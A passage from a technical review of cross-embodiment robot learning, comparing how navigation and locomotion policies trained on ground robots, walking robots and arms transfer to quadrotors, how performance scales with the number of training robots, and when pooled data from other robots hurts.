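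Shah and colleagues kept the drone in a horizontal plane 1 m above the ground, so it moved as a ground robot would, and its own flight controller kept it balanced. The test shows that a network trained only on data from ground robots can steer a drone, but it doesn't show how such a network would handle climbing, diving or fast turns.

The next version, *ViNT* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023), provides weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. It lists a drone among the five platforms used, but its comparison across robots covers three wheeled robots and a quadruped. It also states that the model cannot control a quadcopter's altitude.

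Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, trained one policy on data from robot arms, ground robots and cars. They also tested it on a Tello drone, which succeeded in 95% of trials whether or not the training data included arms. The drone's camera lens differed from the other robots', and it did badly wherever corners were hard to see, so perception rather than flight limited it. They therefore tested it in rooms with bright objects at the corners, while the other robots ran in ordinary rooms.

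*Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2025) dropped the common action format. Its model, CrossFormer, learned from 900,000 trajectories on 20 kinds of robot. The same weights controlled arms, wheeled robots, quadrupeds and quadcopters about as well as policies made for each type. The project page, *CrossFormer* (2024), reports that forcing all robots into one format sometimes worsened performance on difficult navigation.

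*Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025) describes a policy that learned on a simulated wheeled robot and then flew a real drone without changes. The policy set the forward speed, up to 0.4 m/s, and the turning rate while the drone flew at a fixed height on two routes through open space. The paper calls this result preliminary. Reaching 0.4 m/s within a second takes a tilt of only about 2 degrees. With an attitude lag of 0.19 s, the drone would end up about 8 cm behind a point mass given the same commands.

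The network in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) instead commands thrust and body rates directly from camera images, and was trained specifically for quadrotors. Its training combines a teacher that has access to the true state, imitation, and reinforcement learning. The network reached an 84% success rate in a real building it had not been trained in.

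### Performance as the number of training robots grows

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives the most careful curve of how performance on unseen robots changes with the number of training robots. It covers 1,012 simulated walking robots, about a third each of humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods. Each had its own expert, trained by reinforcement learning. One network then learned to copy the experts' joint commands, with a description of each robot's body as an extra input. The researchers reserved a fifth of the robots for testing and trained on between 5% and 100% of the rest.

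The average reward on robots held out of training rose from 18 with about 40 training robots to nearly 30 with all 817. For quadrupeds and hexapods trained on their own class, the gains levelled off at around 100 robots, while humanoids, which fall more easily, kept improving. More data per robot did not make up for having fewer robots, since performance with the smallest set levelled off after about four times as much data per robot. The full policy then walked on two real robots outside the training set, a quadruped and a humanoid, and did worse on the humanoid.

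The curve is a limited guide to quadrotors. The training robots varied in limb size, number of knees and joint range, but robots of the same class shared joint damping and motor type. Those two properties are the closest to a quadrotor's attitude lag, so the study does not show how many training bodies a policy needs to cope with different lags.

The other curves have the same general shape but are harder to interpret. When Fan and colleagues trained on half of their simulated arms, success on unseen arms fell from 63.0% to 56.5%, and with an eighth it fell to 36.2%. They had little more than one demonstration per arm, so training on fewer arms also meant training on less data. In the 2022 navigation work, the score of an unseen wheeled robot in moderately difficult indoor courses rose from about 0.15 with one dataset to 0.59 with two, 0.97 with four and 1.0 with six. Those six datasets came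 from only four kinds of robot, so the added locations may explain most of the gain. The same robot's outdoor score was 1.0 with two datasets and 0.83 with four or six.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) also found in *X-Nav* that a policy distilled from many experts improved as the number of randomly generated wheeled and four-legged robots increased. How the network represents the body matters too. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), a network with memory outperformed one without it on unseen robots, and its lead widened as the training set grew from 25 to 100 robots.

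### When other robots' data do harm

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained one network on 16 simulated walking robots and compared it with separate networks for each. Their method is a form of imitation that gives more weight to actions that turned out well. They used two kinds of data: recordings of good walking, and a mixture in which 70% came from early, clumsy stages of training. The table lists the separate network's reward first and the shared network's second.

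| Robot | Good data | 70% clumsy data |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (quadruped) | 53.5 / 53.5 | 13.8 / 52.4 |
| Unitree Go1 (quadruped) | 54.0 / 54.1 | 14.5 / 40.1 |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 54.1 / 53.4 | 54.5 / 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 79.1 / 78.8 | 78.9 / 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.3 / 63.4 | 39.4 / 37.6 |

Sharing one network across different kinds of robot made no difference with good data, but with clumsy data it greatly helped several quadrupeds and made two humanoids much worse, and the average hid both effects. The network received a description of each body, so it could tell the robots apart. Abe and colleagues trace the damage to updates that improve one robot's commands while worsening another's. These updates became more common with more clumsy data and more kinds of robot. Updating the network on one group of similar robots at a time improved results by up to 39.8%.

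They suggest that the humanoids did worse because the data contained few similar robots. That is only part of the explanation, since two other two-legged robots lost about five points or less. Two more did badly even with networks of their own.

*X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods for adding human demonstrations to a robot's training data often did worse than training on the robot's data alone. Human data helped when the robot could physically carry out the movements, and it helped more on tasks where more of the data met that condition. Point-mass data cause the same problem for a quadrotor, which cannot carry out some of a point mass's movements.

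Data from another body can help a robot learn, but they help less than the robot's own data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a policy succeeded at one task 25% of the time with human demonstrations and 65% with demonstrations from the target robot. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped, but did not match the target robot's demonstrations. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a model trained on pooled data from many robots beat the original methods in four of five settings with little data, but it did not beat a model made for one robot when that robot had plenty of data.

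### Sharing the target or sharing the forces

The experiments mostly support the view that learning where to go transfers between robots more easily than learning how to produce the forces. A policy that learned to choose waypoints from three wheeled robots also steered a quadcopter, but joint commands apparently hardly transferred between classes of walking robot. In the study of 1,012 robots, the policy trained on all three classes earned two to five times the reward of policies trained on one class, on a test set containing all three. It would earn about three times as much as a policy that was excellent on its own class and useless on the others, which is within that range, although the classes' rewards are on different scales.

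This comparison is uncontrolled. The drones flew slowly at a fixed height, and flight controllers kept them stable, whereas the walking robots had to balance themselves. No study here used the same demonstrations to train one policy that outputs waypoints and another that outputs thrust and body rates, then flew both on an aircraft that was not in the data.

Force-level commands do transfer between robots of the same kind. RAPTOR's single network controlled the motors of ten very different real quadrotors, and *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* describes one controller for many humanoid designs. However, this takes a lot of training. The expert policies for the 1,012 walking robots took about five days to train on 160 graphics processors.

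Shared targets can fail on a robot that follows them badly. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) tests one navigation model on three simulated robots. In one environment, the success rate was 99% on wheels, 93% on four legs and 40% on a humanoid. In another, the humanoid completed 92% of the route on average but succeeded in only 21% of trials. The paper describes performance as maintained across bodies, but its humanoid results contradict this.

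A shared command also has to have the same effect on both robots. Yang and colleagues point out that two arms can respond differently to an identical command because their controllers use different gains or axes. They aligned the axes in their datasets by hand and still had to spend eight hours recording 400 demonstrations on their own arms, though they needed none for the quadcopter.
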